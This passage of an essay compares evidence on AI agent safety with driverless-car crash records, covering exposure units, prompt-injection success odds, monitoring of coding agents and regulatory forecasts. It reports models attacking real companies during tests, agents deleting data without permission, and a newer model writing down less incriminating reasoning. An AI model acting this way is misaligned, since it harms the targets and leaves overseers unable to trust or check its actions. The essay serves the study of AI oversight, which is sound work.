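A company that replaces its model also has to start collecting safety evidence again, and newer models aren't always safer. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, the earlier Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, Mythos 5 in 82%, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A company that had collected 3 million clean tasks with one of these models would have learned little about the safety of the next.

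A change of users can matter just as much. An agent used only by a company's own staff has rarely faced anyone trying to trick it, and that changes as soon as the public can use it. Waymo's record has similar gaps, such as snow and new software, but streets in Denver and Phoenix have more in common than a payroll system and a hospital database do.

### No common unit and few human benchmarks

Researchers can disagree about how to weight a mile of driving, but its length is fixed, whereas an AI agent's "task" could be a single reply or a day of programming. Anthropic's incidents show how much the choice of unit matters. By its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

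| Exposure | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the model had little opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts. A company that wanted to look safe would choose that rate, much as a driverless-car company could once have added easy freeway miles. Neither rate predicts what a model will do when it has both a hacking task and a live connection.

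Human benchmarks for AI agents are also scarce. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex, with two models. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 attempts by the newer model, GPT-6 Astra (about one in 1,600), and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Human programmers also sometimes use a password they shouldn't or delete the wrong files, but there is no database of these incidents like the ones police keep for car crashes. A company could run the same monitor on its programmers' work, although they might behave better if they knew they were being monitored.

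Most agents also have nothing like a fixed route. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes a database of 67 agents, 75% of which specialize in general computer use or software engineering. A safety case for an agent can take the same form as one for a car, but it needs to state where the agent will operate. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions whether the standard definition, which refers to "a given operating environment", still works when the environment changes and nobody can define it completely. This problem would be bigger for an agent that may work on any website than for a car on the streets.

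### Attackers and identical copies

Few people try to make a robotaxi crash, but many would like to hijack an agent with access to a bank account. They can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model.

A failure rate of 0.21% would be excellent if failures came at random, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, 1,000 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can then repeat whatever worked. Crash rates are measured in ordinary traffic, where cars face no such attacker. For AI agents, a low incident rate from a period without determined attackers provides little reassurance.

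An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. In all four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's report, the model attacked the same real company. Waymo's cars also stalled together, but that involved at most a few thousand cars, while a popular model may be running in millions of places at once.

Identical copies also weaken the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose the 3 million clean tasks are 3,000 kinds of task, repeated 1,000 times each, and the agent either always fails at a given kind or never does. The company then has only 3,000 independent trials. It can conclude that the agent fails at fewer than one kind in 1,000, a much weaker result than one in a million.

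### Full logs and faster exposure

In other respects, evidence about agents could become much better than evidence about cars. Waymo needed years to drive 271 million miles, while a large AI company can log that many tasks far sooner and search all of them. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

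Investigators can also rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 and found that the model attacked much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorized the attack, which suggests a possible remedy. To try something similar, crash investigators must first reconstruct the collision in a simulator.

But an investigation with complete logs can still miss things. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. The company also said at first that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, then later admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. Such statements may become less useful, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. A transcript also may not show the damage to the company that was attacked.

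The larger obstacle is that outside evaluators generally can't see evidence from real usage, because conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Its researchers tried the replay method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, as an outsider would have to. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative. METR has an agreement to examine Anthropic's transcripts and interview its staff, initially for eight weeks. This access depends on the company's consent, as Waymo's mileage figures do.

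### Forecasts by type of use

For narrow, repetitive work such as processing refunds, insurers will probably start to base premiums on agents' claims within a few years, if customers share their records. Swiss Re could compare Waymo with human drivers after only 25 million miles because property claims were common and it already had the figures for humans. Refund errors are common too, and many businesses know how often their clerks made them.

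Agents that write software or manage a company's systems are more likely to gain access in stages, as Waymo did in California. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a path from sandboxes to monitored internal use and then to outside customers. If buyers demand a single safety number, developers will probably advertise how rarely a person has to step in. That figure would mislead buyers for the same reasons that disengagement rates did.

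For agents that shop and bank for consumers, lawmakers will probably decide who pays the victim before they decide how often an agent may fail, especially if thefts through hijacked agents become common. Britain decided who pays first for driverless cars, in 2018. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, already uses Britain's later Automated Vehicles Act as a model for dividing liability for agents according to how autonomously they act.

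If an agent controls dangerous equipment that an authority already approves, such as some medical devices, the authority will probably want to inspect the developer's evidence and watch tests, as the EU does for driverless vehicles. This is likely only if the agent has a fixed job, because an agent that can do anything on a computer has no equivalent of the set routes and areas in the EU's rules.

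For the most capable general models, the harms that worry lawmakers most are too rare to measure, as deaths were when Waymo opened in Phoenix. So officials will have to rely on safety cases, containment tests and reports of smaller incidents. If Congress gives an agency the power to block a model, a poor test score is less likely to prompt the first use of that power than an incident the developer didn't fully disclose, as with Cruise, or a failed repair, as with Waymo's freeway driving.
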